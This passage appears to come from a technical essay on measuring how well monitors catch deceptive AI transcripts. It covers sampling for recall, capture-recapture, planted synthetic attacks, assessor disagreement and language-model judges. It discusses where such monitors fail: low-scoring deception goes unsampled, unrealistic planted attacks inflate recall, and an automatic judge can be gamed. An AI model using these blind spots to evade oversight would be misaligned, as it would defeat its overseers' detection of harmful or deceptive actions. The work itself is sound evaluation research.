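These 3,000 will most likely contain no positives. Under the rule of three, which Ahmadia and colleagues recommend for this case, if a random sample of n items contains no positives, the true share is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the share were 3/n, the chance of drawing none would be only about 5%. Here the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 98 of the 98,300 transcripts. Monitor A caught 60 positives, so its recall lies between 60/(80 + 98) and 60/80, or 34% and 75%.

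That range contains the true value, 60%, but it is too wide for most decisions. It is wide because 3,000 transcripts from this group contain only 0.6 positives on average, so the estimate of A's recall depends on which of a handful of possible outcomes occurs.

| Positives among the 3,000 | Chance | Estimated number missed by both | A's estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 34% | 33 | 53% |
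| 2 | 10% | 66 | 41% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 98 or more | 34% or less |

None of these estimates is close to 60%. Each transcript labeled deceptive in the sample represents about 33 in the traffic, so wrongly labeling one honest transcript as deceptive lowers the recall estimate as much as correctly labeling a deceptive one.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this kind of estimate for legal searches and found that it tends to be too high when samples are small. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and leaves 3,000 more among the 100,000 documents it doesn't retrieve, so its recall is 25%. When 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents are sampled, the estimates average 31%. If the unretrieved sample contains no relevant documents, the estimated recall is 100%.

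Webber also notes that this gives people who evaluate their own search a reason to use small samples. If a developer reads 300 of the unflagged transcripts instead of 3,000, the chance of finding no positives rises from 54% to 94%, in which case the developer can report that A caught 75% of the known positives. But by the rule of three, up to 983 positives might remain, and A's recall could be as low as 6%. Reporting the lower bound with the estimate removes the advantage of the smaller sample.

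The method for calculating the interval also affects how reliable it is. In Webber's simulations of legal searches, a standard method based on the normal curve produced "95%" intervals that contained the true recall only 86% of the time. He recommends a Bayesian method, whose intervals contained the true recall 95% of the time. It starts from a weak assumption about how many relevant documents each group contains, updates it with the sample, and simulates the resulting range of recall. One team in a 2009 TREC evaluation of legal search had an estimated recall of 87%. The normal method gave an interval of 83% to 90%, and Webber's gave 62% to 88%.

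Even a good interval may leave out some of the uncertainty. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, with 10,000 estimated to be relevant from a first sample. Reviewers then read 1,500 of the 491,500 documents that the search rejected and find ten relevant ones. This gives a recall of 67%, with an interval of 41% to 83%. But the calculation treats the 10,000 as exact even though it is also a sample estimate, so the real interval is wider.

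To reduce the margin for A's recall to 10 points, assessors would have to read about 21,300 of the unflagged transcripts as well as the flagged ones, for a total of 23,000 labels. That is about half the number of labels that simple random sampling would need on the same 100,000 transcripts, but it would still take 460 hours of reading.

An evaluator who uses these labels both to set a monitor's threshold and to report its recall will tend to overestimate recall, as Lewis and colleagues show. Suppose reviewers read until they have found half of the relevant documents in a test sample, then stop and report a recall of 50%. If the sample contains ten relevant documents, the true recall at that point averages about 45%, because the reviewers stop as soon as the sample reaches the target, which is partly luck. The same calculation applies to a developer who lowers a monitor's threshold until it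 catches half of ten labelled positives. A second sample, used only for reporting, avoids the bias.

### Choosing where to sample

Because deceptive transcripts are unevenly spread, it helps to sample some transcripts more heavily than others. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If a stratum has N transcripts and r of the n sampled are deceptive, the stratum contains an estimated N × r/n deceptive transcripts. Adding these estimates across all strata gives the estimated total.

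When several systems have searched the same collection, Webber recommends grouping documents by which systems retrieved them. For two monitors, this gives the four rows of the table for A and B: both, only A, only B, and neither. TREC's legal evaluations used such strata and sampled only sparsely from the documents that no system had retrieved. Sampling can also reveal errors in a pool. For a TREC evaluation in 2006, assessors first judged a shallow pool and then a random sample of further documents. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) reports that the search systems ranked somewhat differently when scored on the sample than when scored on the pool.

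An evaluator could also create a separate stratum for near misses, the unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. Suppose the top 5,000 contain 12 of the 20 positives that both monitors missed. Assessors read all 5,000, which brings the known positives to 92. They then read 3,000 of the remaining 93,300 transcripts and find no positives. Up to 93 positives might remain, so A's recall lies between 32% and 65%. Without the near-miss stratum, the range was 34% to 75%. The 5,000 extra labels lowered the top of the range but didn't raise the bottom, which depends almost entirely on the transcripts with low scores.

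Importance sampling takes this further by giving every transcript its own chance of selection. Labels from such a sample need weights, because otherwise the transcripts with a high chance of selection would count too much. The standard weight is one divided by the probability that the transcript ended up in the sample. A positive that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten positives, for itself and nine like it that the draw left out. With πᵢ as the probability for transcript i,

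estimated recall = (sum of 1/πᵢ over sampled positives that the monitor flagged) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all sampled positives)

If assessors read every flagged transcript, each of those has a weight of 1. Transcripts in the random sample of 3,000 each have a weight of 98,300/3,000, or about 33, as in the table above. *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Li and Kanoulas, 2017) points out that such samples can also provide fair scores for systems built after the assessors made their judgments. The estimated totals have no systematic error. Estimated recall is a ratio of two such totals, so it has a small bias, which usually shrinks as the sample grows.

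Marchant and Rubinstein derive the selection probabilities that give the lowest variance. Worked out for recall, their formula gives each transcript a probability proportional to

√p × (1 − R) if the monitor flagged it, or √p × R if it didn't

where p is the chance that the transcript is positive. In the invented traffic, with p taken from the four rows of the table, this assigns about 84% of the labels for A's recall to transcripts that neither monitor flagged. Each of these has only one chance in 4,915 of being positive, but there are so many of them that they cause most of the uncertainty. Webber reached a similar conclusion by simulation: giving 80% of the labels to unretrieved documents kept the interval for recall close to its narrowest, though it left few labels for estimating precision.

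The evaluator doesn't know p or R in advance, so Marchant and Rubinstein's method learns them during the evaluation:

1. It estimates p for each item from the scores of the classifier it is testing.
2. It draws a small batch of items with the best probabilities according to these estimates.
3. Assessors label the batch, and the method records each item's weight.
4. It updates its estimates from the new labels and draws the next batch.

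They tested this on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. One dataset, which matched product listings from two shops, had 1,075 negatives for each positive, almost the same base rate as in the invented traffic. Simple random sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured likely positives. After 2,000 labels, the new method was the best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. Simple random sampling was competitive on a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

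The savings in labels can also be small or negative. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines strata with importance sampling to estimate a classifier's error rate. With 100 labels on images of handwritten digits, random sampling had about nine times the mean squared error of this method. But on a small set of breast cancer cases, the classifier's scores predicted its errors poorly, and importance sampling without strata did slightly worse than random sampling. Adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

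### Positives with low scores

These methods work well when the score used for sampling is high for most positives. A deception monitor's own score may be a poor choice, because the evaluator wants to know about the positives the monitor missed, and many of these have low scores.

Suppose that 20 deceptive transcripts look ordinary to the monitor, so each has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being sampled. In 98% of evaluations, the sample includes none of them, so the estimated total leaves out all 20. In the other 2%, the sample usually includes one, which counts as 1,000 positives. The average over many evaluations is the correct 20, but an evaluator normally runs only one. Its confidence interval will probably be far too narrow, because the evaluator calculates it from labels that include none of these transcripts.

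If the evaluator never samples transcripts below some score, those transcripts have zero probability of being selected, and no weighting can correct for their absence. Sampling by one monitor's score also gives large, unstable weights to deceptive transcripts that only other monitors flag, so the comparison between monitors can have a form of pool bias.

One remedy is to reserve some of the labels for plain random draws, which guarantees every transcript a minimum chance of selection. If 3,000 labels go to random draws from the unflagged transcripts, no positive can have a weight much above 33. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest such a mixture for people who want to reuse their labels for other measures. Another remedy is to guide the sampling with scores from several detectors that work in different ways, such as a text monitor and a probe. This helps only with positives that at least one of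 them scores highly.

### Verification bias in medical tests

Doctors have the same problem when they evaluate a medical test. A definitive examination such as a biopsy is expensive or risky, so patients who test positive are much more likely to have one. If researchers calculate the test's recall, which doctors call sensitivity, only from patients who had the examination, they leave out most of the people whose disease the test missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes analysed this error, called verification bias, in 1983 and proposed a correction.

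Their method uses the patients who had the definitive examination to estimate the disease rate for each test result, then applies that rate to everyone with the same result. Suppose assessors read all 1,000 transcripts that monitor A flagged and find 60 positives, then read a random 5,000 of the 99,000 it didn't flag and find two more. Counting only the transcripts they read, A's recall is 60/62, or 97%. The correction scales the two positives up to 2/5,000 × 99,000, or about 40, which lowers A's recall to about 60/100, or 60%.

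The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result, those who had the definitive examination are no more likely to be ill than those who didn't. This holds by design when the cases to be checked are chosen at random. But assessors usually read an unflagged transcript for a reason, such as a user's complaint or a flag from another monitor, so the transcripts they read may be more likely to be deceptive than the ones they don't.

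For example, suppose the evaluator reads A's flags and the 700 transcripts that only B flagged, and finds 20 positives among those 700. Applying that rate to all 99,000 transcripts that A did not flag gives 2,829 missed positives and a recall for A of 2%. The uncorrected figure is 60/80, or 75%, so the correction makes the estimate much worse. Begg and Greenes's method can allow for recorded characteristics that influence which cases are examined, so the evaluator could treat the transcripts B flagged as a separate group. The evaluator would then have no labels for the 98,300 transcripts that neither monitor flagged, and would see that more reading was necessary.

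### Counting the overlap between two monitors

Capture-recapture appears to remove the need to read any unflagged transcripts. Ecologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a third of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish.

With two monitors, the positives that A catches play the role of the marked fish. B catches 60 positives, and A also caught 40 of these. If A catches two thirds of all positives, just as it catches two thirds of B's, the total is

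60 × 60 / 40 = 90

This estimate is closer to the true total of 100 than the 80 positives that assessors have found, and it requires labels only for the 1,700 flagged transcripts. A's estimated recall is then 67%, compared with a true value of 60%.

The estimate is too low because it assumes that B's chance of catching a positive doesn't depend on whether A caught it. If that were true, the monitors would have only 36 positives in common, not 40. The overlap may be larger because some positives are easier for both monitors to catch. For example, each monitor might catch 80% of 50 easy positives and 40% of the 50 hard ones.

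| | Positives | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Hard | 50 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 90 |

The method gives the right total for each group separately, because the two monitors' catches are independent within a group, but it gives the wrong total when the groups are combined. An evaluator who could tell easy cases from hard ones could estimate each group's total separately. The usual 95% confidence interval for the combined estimate, about 81 to 99, doesn't include the true total, because it accounts for chance but not for the monitors' tendency to catch the same cases.

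The estimate can also be too high. If a text monitor mainly catches deception that shows in the wording and a probe mainly catches deception that doesn't, they will have few positives in common. With an overlap of 30 instead of 40, the estimate would be 120. Positives that neither monitor could ever catch don't affect the calculation, so the estimate would be the same even if there were another 100 of them.

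Two monitors built by the same team, or trained on the same examples, are likely to make similar mistakes, so their capture-recapture total is best read as a rough minimum. A random sample of unflagged transcripts can check that total, but at this base rate the sample would have to be large to distinguish 90 positives from 100.

### Planting known positives

An evaluator can create positives instead of searching for them, by adding transcripts known to contain deception to the monitor's input and counting how many it flags. Since every planted transcript is a positive, 92 are enough to estimate a recall of 60% to within 10 points, whereas a random sample of the traffic would need 92,000 labels. AISI's sandbox tests and model organisms provide known positives in much the same way.

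Anthropic and OpenAI use this method to test monitors on their own staff's AI agents, according to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. At both companies, language models review transcripts of what agents have already done, then human reviewers examine the flagged transcripts and decide whether to act. Both companies test these monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts they construct to include harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. GovAI knew of no other company that had published information about such monitoring.

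GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge from these publications how well the monitoring works overall. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but this measures the recall of only one step in the process, because later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone sees it.

Grossman and Cormack make the same criticism of legal searches. Vendors often report only the recall of their software, leaving out the keyword search before it and the human review after it. If these three steps have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole process finds only 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of the relevant documents.

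Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agents' transcripts, the monitor flags 80% of the attacks in them, later filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of the attacks they see. Multiplying these rates shows that the whole system detects about 49% of attacks, even though the monitor's own recall is 80%. The result is exact only if the company measures each rate on the attacks passed on by the previous step.

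Three of GovAI's five recommendations would supply the missing numbers. GovAI asks companies to publish what share of their models' output they monitor, what share of synthetic attacks reach human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. It also asks how long detection takes, because these monitors read transcripts only after the agent has acted, and an attack discovered weeks later may already have done its damage.

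Reviewers should not know which transcripts are planted. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the expected answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people who knew the result. Mixing planted attacks with ordinary flags, and making them look alike, helps keep reviewers from telling which are planted. An evaluator could also plant attacks in the random sample of unflagged transcripts that assessors read. If the assessors miss half of the planted attacks, finding no positives in the rest of the sample is weaker evidence that there are none.

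GovAI's remaining recommendation is that synthetic attacks should resemble real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of blunt sabotage and 30% of subtle sabotage. If 80% of the planted attacks are blunt, its measured recall is 82%. If 80% of real attacks are subtle, its true recall is 43%. Planting more attacks in the same proportions narrows the confidence interval around 82% but doesn't move the estimate toward 43%. Publishing the recall for each type of attack would let readers apply their own assumptions about the mix, but it wouldn't measure recall on types of attack that nobody thought to plant.

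OpenAI also reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. These are real cases, so they avoid the problem of artificial attacks. GovAI objects that the result means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

The check is a form of capture-recapture in which the employees' reports are the second catch, so it also overestimates recall when the monitor and the employees both tend to find the easy cases. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard positives, suppose a monitor catches all of the easy ones and ten of the hard ones. If employees report only easy cases, the monitor will match every report, although its recall is 60%. A small number of reports also leaves the estimate uncertain. By the rule of three, 30 matches out of 30 would show that the monitor catches at least about 90% of the kind of case that employees report, while five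 out of five would be consistent with a recall of little more than half.

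## Do rankings of monitors survive disagreement between assessors?

Every estimate of recall so far has been calculated as if the assessor's labels were correct. A second assessor would label some of the same transcripts differently, and the monitors' scores would change. Search researchers have studied this since the 1960s by having several people judge the same documents. They have usually found that the ranking of search systems changes much less than the labels do.

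### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two assessors, X and Y, separately read the 1,700 transcripts that monitor A or monitor B flagged. Each marks 80 as deceptive, but they have only 50 of these in common.

| | Y: deceptive | Y: honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: deceptive | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| X: honest | 30 | 1,590 | 1,620 |
| Total | 80 | 1,620 | 1,700 |

Raw agreement is the share of transcripts that both assessors labeled the same way, here 1,640 out of 1,700, or 96.5%. Most of those are transcripts that both labeled honest. Overlap leaves these out and divides the number of transcripts that both assessors marked deceptive by the number that at least one did, here 50 out of 110, or 45%.

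Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. The Stanford NLP Group gives the formula as

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If X and Y had each picked 80 transcripts at random, they would have agreed on (80/1,700)² + (1,620/1,700)², or 91.0%, of the 1,700. Kappa is therefore (0.965 − 0.910)/(1 − 0.910), or 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a widely used scale, 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial" agreement.

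Kappa also depends on how common positives are. If X and Y had each marked half of the transcripts as positive and still agreed on 96.5% of all transcripts, kappa would be 0.93.

### Search rankings under other people's labels

The best-known experiment is in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000). The person who wrote each TREC-4 topic had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors then judged up to 200 of the documents the writer had called relevant and 200 of those the writer had called irrelevant. The experiment used 48 topics and 14 assessors.

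*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the overlap with the original assessor's relevant documents averaged 0.42 for one set of new labels and 0.49 for the other. These figures overstate agreement because the new assessors read 91% of the documents that the original assessor had called relevant but only 14% of the rest, so they had little chance to find relevant documents that the original assessor had rejected. For the whole pool, the paper estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35. An evaluator who has a balanced sample of transcripts labelled twice will overstate agreement in the same way.

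Voorhees then ranked the search systems by MAP many times, using different combinations of the three assessors' labels. The mean Kendall's τ between these rankings was 0.938, according to a NIST slide. For the 33 systems that searched the full collection, this means that two rankings would order about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems differently. But the systems' scores did change with the assessor.

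*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on a 2019 collection widely used to test neural search systems. The collection has four grades of relevance and 43 topics, each a short web query with no account of what the searcher wanted. Eight retrieval researchers relabelled it, two for each topic. Overlap with the original labels was 0.15 on the four-grade scale and between 0.45 and 0.48 with the grades reduced to two. The paper defines overlap as the share of all judgments in common, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those for TREC-4. The rankings had a mean τ of 0.897, which means that about one pair of systems in 20 changed order. The mean was 0.879 when the alternative labels came only from the new annotators.

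Much of the disagreement came from annotators interpreting the queries differently. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone whose sibling has the condition. The other imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and needed only the connection between them, so this annotator rejected nearly every passage.

Rankings were stable on average, but some systems moved a lot, especially those built on large language models or trained to imitate them. When two systems often swapped places despite a large difference in score, one usually relied on a large language model and the other was a different kind of neural system. Comparing a text monitor with an activation monitor also involves two different kinds of system.

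Parry and colleagues also asked how long such a collection stays useful. They ranked the passages by the new annotators' grades and scored that ranking against the official labels, as if it came from a search system. The annotators' nDCG@10 was about 0.81, and the best search systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scores much higher may have learned the original assessors' opinions rather than become better at search. The collection can still separate weak systems from strong ones, but it has little use left for choosing among the best.

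Monitors can be checked in the same way. Y has 62.5% recall and 62.5% precision when measured against X's labels. A monitor that reached 80% on both would agree with X more closely than Y, another careful reader, does. Unless X is a better assessor than Y, further improvement on that test might only mean that the monitor has learned X's labeling habits.

### Why the order held, and whether it would for monitors

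Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton found the same stability in 1968. *Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) recounts two of their explanations: search experiments average over many queries, and assessors disagreed mostly about borderline documents.

Averaging helps a monitor test much less. TREC-4's assessors relabelled an average of 105 relevant documents for each topic, or about 5,000 in all, whereas X and Y each have 80 positives under a single definition. A and B both have a measured recall of 75% by X's labels. Suppose Y's 30 deletions and 30 additions fall at random, in the same proportions as X's positives. The difference between the monitors' recalls by Y's labels would then average zero, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Over fifty independent tests of this size, the standard deviation of the average difference would be less than 1 point. With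 one test, the choice of assessor could produce differences of a few points between monitors.

The other explanation fails if the assessors disagree about particular types of case. Suppose assessor X counts lies told in role-play as deception but not misleading omissions, and assessor Y does the reverse. Monitor A is a text monitor that detects omissions. Monitor B is a probe trained on instructed lies, so it flags many lies told in character but few omissions.

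| | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by X | 40 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Role-play lies that Y removes | 12 | 2 | 16 | 30 |
| Omissions that Y adds | 12 | 16 | 2 | 30 |
| Marked by Y | 40 | 34 | 6 | 80 |

Under Y's labels, A's recall is 74/80, or 92.5%, and B's is 46/80, or 57.5%. Kappa is 0.61, the same as when the disagreements fell at random. An evaluator therefore can't determine from a single agreement figure whether the ranking would stay the same with a different assessor. TREC-4's rankings were stable even though the averaged label counts in the 2012 paper imply a kappa of only about 0.44.

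Palotti and colleagues show that a consistent difference in definition can change a ranking even with many topics. The systems they ranked searched for health information, and paid medical students supplied the official labels. Replacing one paid student's labels with another's gave a τ between 0.90 and 0.96, but this is weak evidence because only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid assessors. Replacing the paid students' labels with those of unpaid medical students, on 44 queries, gave a τ between 0.64 and 0.81, depending on the measure. Using laypeople's labels instead gave a τ between 0.67 and 0.75.

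The unpaid students tended to judge whether a page matched the words of the query, but the task was to judge whether it supported the correct diagnosis. They were in effect using a different definition, and averaging over more queries doesn't remove a consistent difference in one direction.

The direction of an assessor's errors also matters. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, simulated assessors who make systematic mistakes and found that those who called too many documents relevant could change the rankings substantially, while overcautious assessors left them stable. Rare positives create a similar asymmetry. If an assessor overlooks half of the 80 deceptive transcripts at random, A and B can still be compared on the remaining 40, though less precisely. An assessor who marks 5% of the 1,620 honest transcripts as deceptive adds 81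 false positives, more than the 80 real ones.

### How far people agree about deception

Several studies have had more than one person label the same model transcripts, with quite different instructions.

For *DECOR* (2026), two researchers who specialise in deception by language models checked 600 scenarios for invented facts, omitted risks and evasive wording. For *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), two researchers labelled answers to software requests using the automatic judge's criteria. In half of the cases, they had to decide whether the model had recognised that a request was infeasible or contradictory and still given a misleading answer. *Four Bridges* (2026) likewise gave three annotators its classifier's rubric for judging an agent's conduct in a game. For *Lies We Can See* (2026), annotators marked 23 kinds of behaviour step by step in game logs, which required them to infer an impostor's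 intent.

In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), 247 people recruited online read a conversation and answered four yes-or-no questions about the means of influence in it. They then saw passages that automatic scorers had picked out, and said whether each of the scorers' classifications was correct.

| Study | Assessors | Labelled more than once | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DECOR* | 2 experts | 600 scenarios | κ = 0.87 for the model's reasoning, 0.84 for its responses |
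| *SWE-DeceptionBench* | 2 researchers | 100 responses | 92% and 90% raw agreement on two kinds of deception |
| *Lies We Can See* | Human annotators | 48 game logs | κ = 0.79 |
| *Four Bridges* | 3 annotators | 24 runs | α = 0.71 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | 247 online workers, 2 per transcript | 53 transcripts | κ = 0.27 for the questions, 0.14 for the passages |

*Four Bridges* reports Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is related to kappa and works for any number of assessors. By the usual convention, an α of 0.71 supports only tentative conclusions.

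The specialists agreed with each other far more often than the online workers did, but the tasks differ too much to attribute this to expertise alone. Researchers on one project may also share an understanding of the definition that goes beyond its wording. Their agreement shows that they can apply the definition consistently, but another team might apply it just as consistently in a different way, as the two groups of medical students did.

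The online workers' figures also show why raw agreement needs to be corrected for chance. They agreed on 76% of the passages and only 68% of the questions, but kappa was lower for the passages because the formula puts chance agreement there at 72%. Chance agreement was presumably that high because most people accepted most of the scorers' findings. *SWE-DeceptionBench*'s 92% agreement is hard to interpret because chance agreement depends on how often the two researchers called responses deceptive. Kappa would be 0.84 if both had called half of the responses deceptive, but 0.56 if both had called a tenth deceptive.

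Some published figures do not measure agreement between human assessors. *LH-Deception* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.73 between an automatic auditor and three experts who labelled ten long interactions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) let people answer "Unclear" and then excluded those items when comparing its monitor with the majority label. That is reasonable for checking clear cases, but it removes the cases on which people are most likely to disagree.

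There is some evidence that disagreement between assessors depends on the type of case. In *DECOR*, kappa for the responses was 0.84 overall and above 0.80 in most domains, but it fell to 0.55 in scenarios about education, which an evaluator who saw only the overall figure would miss.

### Careless errors and different definitions

How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, investigated the causes in a TREC evaluation of legal search. Law students and contract attorneys had labelled documents for seven requests. The competing teams could appeal any label to the senior lawyer who had defined what the request covered, and whose decision was final. The teams appealed 2,976 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 89% of them.

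Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels and judged only about 5% to be arguable, though they had expected most to be borderline. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in the remaining 5% or so. One reviewer, looking for documents about the destruction of evidence, had rejected an email whose author planned to be "shredding 'till 11am". A message about where to store original guarantees was one of the few arguable cases.

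This probably understates the share of arguable cases, because the teams had little reason to appeal labels they thought debatable, as the 2012 paper on assessor disagreement points out. The senior lawyers weren't perfectly consistent either. When Grossman, one of those lawyers, looked again at ten decisions that Cormack had questioned, she contradicted herself on three and called two arguable.

Duplicate documents can reveal inconsistent labelling without anyone having to decide which label is right. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson (2011), in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements*, searched eight years of TREC collections for pairs of nearly identical documents in which the assessor had marked at least one as relevant. In 15% to 19% of these pairs, the two documents had opposite labels. The documents in inconsistent pairs were also further apart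 in the reading order. In one large web collection, an average of 213 documents separated them, compared with 131 for consistent pairs. Some of these errors may therefore occur because an assessor's standard shifts over time. An evaluator can show assessors a few transcripts twice, some days apart, to find out how much of the disagreement between X and Y would occur even if they shared a definition.

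The natural way to correct careless errors is adjudication, in which a third person reads the disputed transcripts and decides on each label without seeing who chose which. X and Y disagree on 60 transcripts, which would take just over an hour at 50 an hour. The adjudicator should also read a sample of the transcripts on which X and Y agree, since both may have missed the same thing.

When assessors disagree about the definition of deception, adjudication replaces their two opinions with a third. If the adjudicator decides that lies told in role-play don't count, that rule belongs in the written definition, and someone must apply it to every role-play transcript, including those that X and Y both marked. To find such disagreements, the evaluator can ask assessors to record the type of case and the reason for each positive label, then calculate agreement for each type. Parry and colleagues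 similarly had annotators write down what they took each query to mean.

Some cases will stay arguable, and graded labels can keep them separate. With the grades "clearly deceptive", "arguable" and "clearly honest", an evaluator can score each monitor twice, counting the arguable transcripts first as positives and then as negatives. *AgentDecept* tested nine models and reports decisive verdicts for 85% to 99% of each model's runs. It keeps uncertain verdicts separate, but all its verdicts rely on a language model's votes. Assessors can also apply a middle grade inconsistently. In the two web collections with three grades that Scholer and colleagues studied, 82% and 72% of the inconsistent pairs had one document marked "not relevant" and the other "partially relevant".

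The evaluator can also leave the disagreement unresolved and score the monitors under several sets of labels. A NIST slide lists the sets used in one such study: each judge's own labels, the adjudicated labels, the strict majority, the union (anything at least one judge marked) and the intersection (only what all the judges marked). In the case where X and Y differ over role-play and omissions, four of these sets give the following results.

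| Labels | Positives | A's measured recall | B's measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 75% | 75% |
| Y | 80 | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Intersection | 50 | 92% | 64% |
| Union | 110 | 80% | 67% |

Search researchers often build additional label sets by taking one assessor's labels for some topics and another's for the rest. With a single definition of deception, mixing X's and Y's labels across transcripts would obscure their disagreement over role-play, which the evaluator needs to see, so each assessor's labels should stay together. Here A's lead over B ranges from 0 to 35 points. Developers have good reason to prefer A if they care about omissions, but not if they care about lies told in role-play.

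## Can a language model supply the missing labels?

Human assessors can read only a small part of the traffic, and they disagree about some of what they read. A language model could read all 98,300 transcripts that neither monitor flagged and apply the same written definition of deception to each. Search researchers have experimented with such models, usually called judges, since early 2023 and still disagree about whether a judge can replace human assessors.

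### Judges that reproduce search rankings

Microsoft has used language models alongside human labellers to evaluate its search engine, Bing, since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) is a public version of the method. It prompts a language model to grade a passage against a query on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (devoted to answering it).

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested UMBRELA, a tool that grades relevance using OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 77 rankings from 19 teams at TREC. UMBRELA and NIST's assessors separately graded the same pools of results for 27 topics, and the researchers ranked the systems using each set of grades. Kendall's τ between the two system rankings was 0.89 for nDCG on the first 20 results and 0.93 for recall in the first 100. The researchers concluded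 that the model's labels could replace manual ones for ranking systems. Having people check or edit the model's grades brought no clear improvement.

This agreement depends on averaging over topics. Within a single topic, the mean τ for nDCG was 0.55, so the two sets of labels would order about 22% of pairs of systems differently. A monitor test with one definition of deception is closer to the single-topic case.

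The model was also more lenient than the assessors. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the assessors graded one level lower, and both gave the top grade to 263 others. One passage gave quiz clues about a Roman commander without naming him. The model inferred that he was Marius, the subject of the query, and gave the passage the top grade, but the assessor marked it as not relevant.

A lenient judge can distort measured recall even when the ranking of systems barely changes. Nelson and colleagues found that their judge's broad standard for relevance lowered measured recall by 17% to 39%, presumably because the extra positives increased the number of items each system had to find. Recall fell by a similar amount for all systems, so most pairs kept their order. MacAvaney and Soldaini (2023), in *One-Shot Labeling for Automatic Relevance Estimation*, gave models one known relevant passage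 per query and had them predict the relevance of the others. The predicted labels ranked systems well on measures that ignore recall, but the models missed so many relevant passages that the researchers considered the method "likely inadequate" for estimating recall.

Even when a judge's labels are used only to rank systems, their reliability can depend on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of search in Brazilian Portuguese, concludes that a judge's labels are usable for comparing systems by nDCG or by the position of the first relevant result, but not by precision or recall in the top ten.

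### When the judge resembles the system

Soboroff (2024) opposes automatic labels in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, although he co-authored the TREC study. He argues that deciding whether a document is relevant is the same task as searching, so a judge is just another search system. Scoring a system against the judge's labels then measures how closely the two agree. A better system loses points for finding relevant documents that the judge rejected. No system can score higher than the judge, and a newer model may look worse than an older one because it corrects the older one's mistakes.

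Human labels also impose a ceiling, but Soboroff accepts it because search engines are meant to understand documents as well as people do. He also allows an exception for a judge that has information the systems lack, such as human relevance judgments for the same topics.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the TREC results in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. They point out that very weak systems raise τ because they are easy to tell apart. Among the 20 best systems, τ between the human and automatic rankings was only 0.51. They acknowledge that some of that disagreement could be noise, since there were 27 topics.

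They also describe a submission that Clarke's team had designed to exploit an automatic judge. The team gathered the top results of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o choose the best. The submission ranked 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what might happen if every team did something similar without meaning to cheat. They reordered every system's results by UMBRELA's grades and scored them against those same grades. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. Among the top five, τ fell to −0.40. Reordering improved the systems by human standards, so UMBRELA was a good search system. That gives developers a reason to build it into their own systems, but it can't fairly evaluate systems that use it.

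Recent studies support the concern about resemblance. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) used models that reorder search results as judges. Each judge rated the system built on its own model highest, followed by systems from the same family. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) recounts earlier findings that judges call too many documents relevant, and that inserting the query's words into a document can push them towards calling it relevant. In TREC's 2025 retrieval-augmented generation track, human assessors still judged relevance, while automatic judging became a task for participants (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026).

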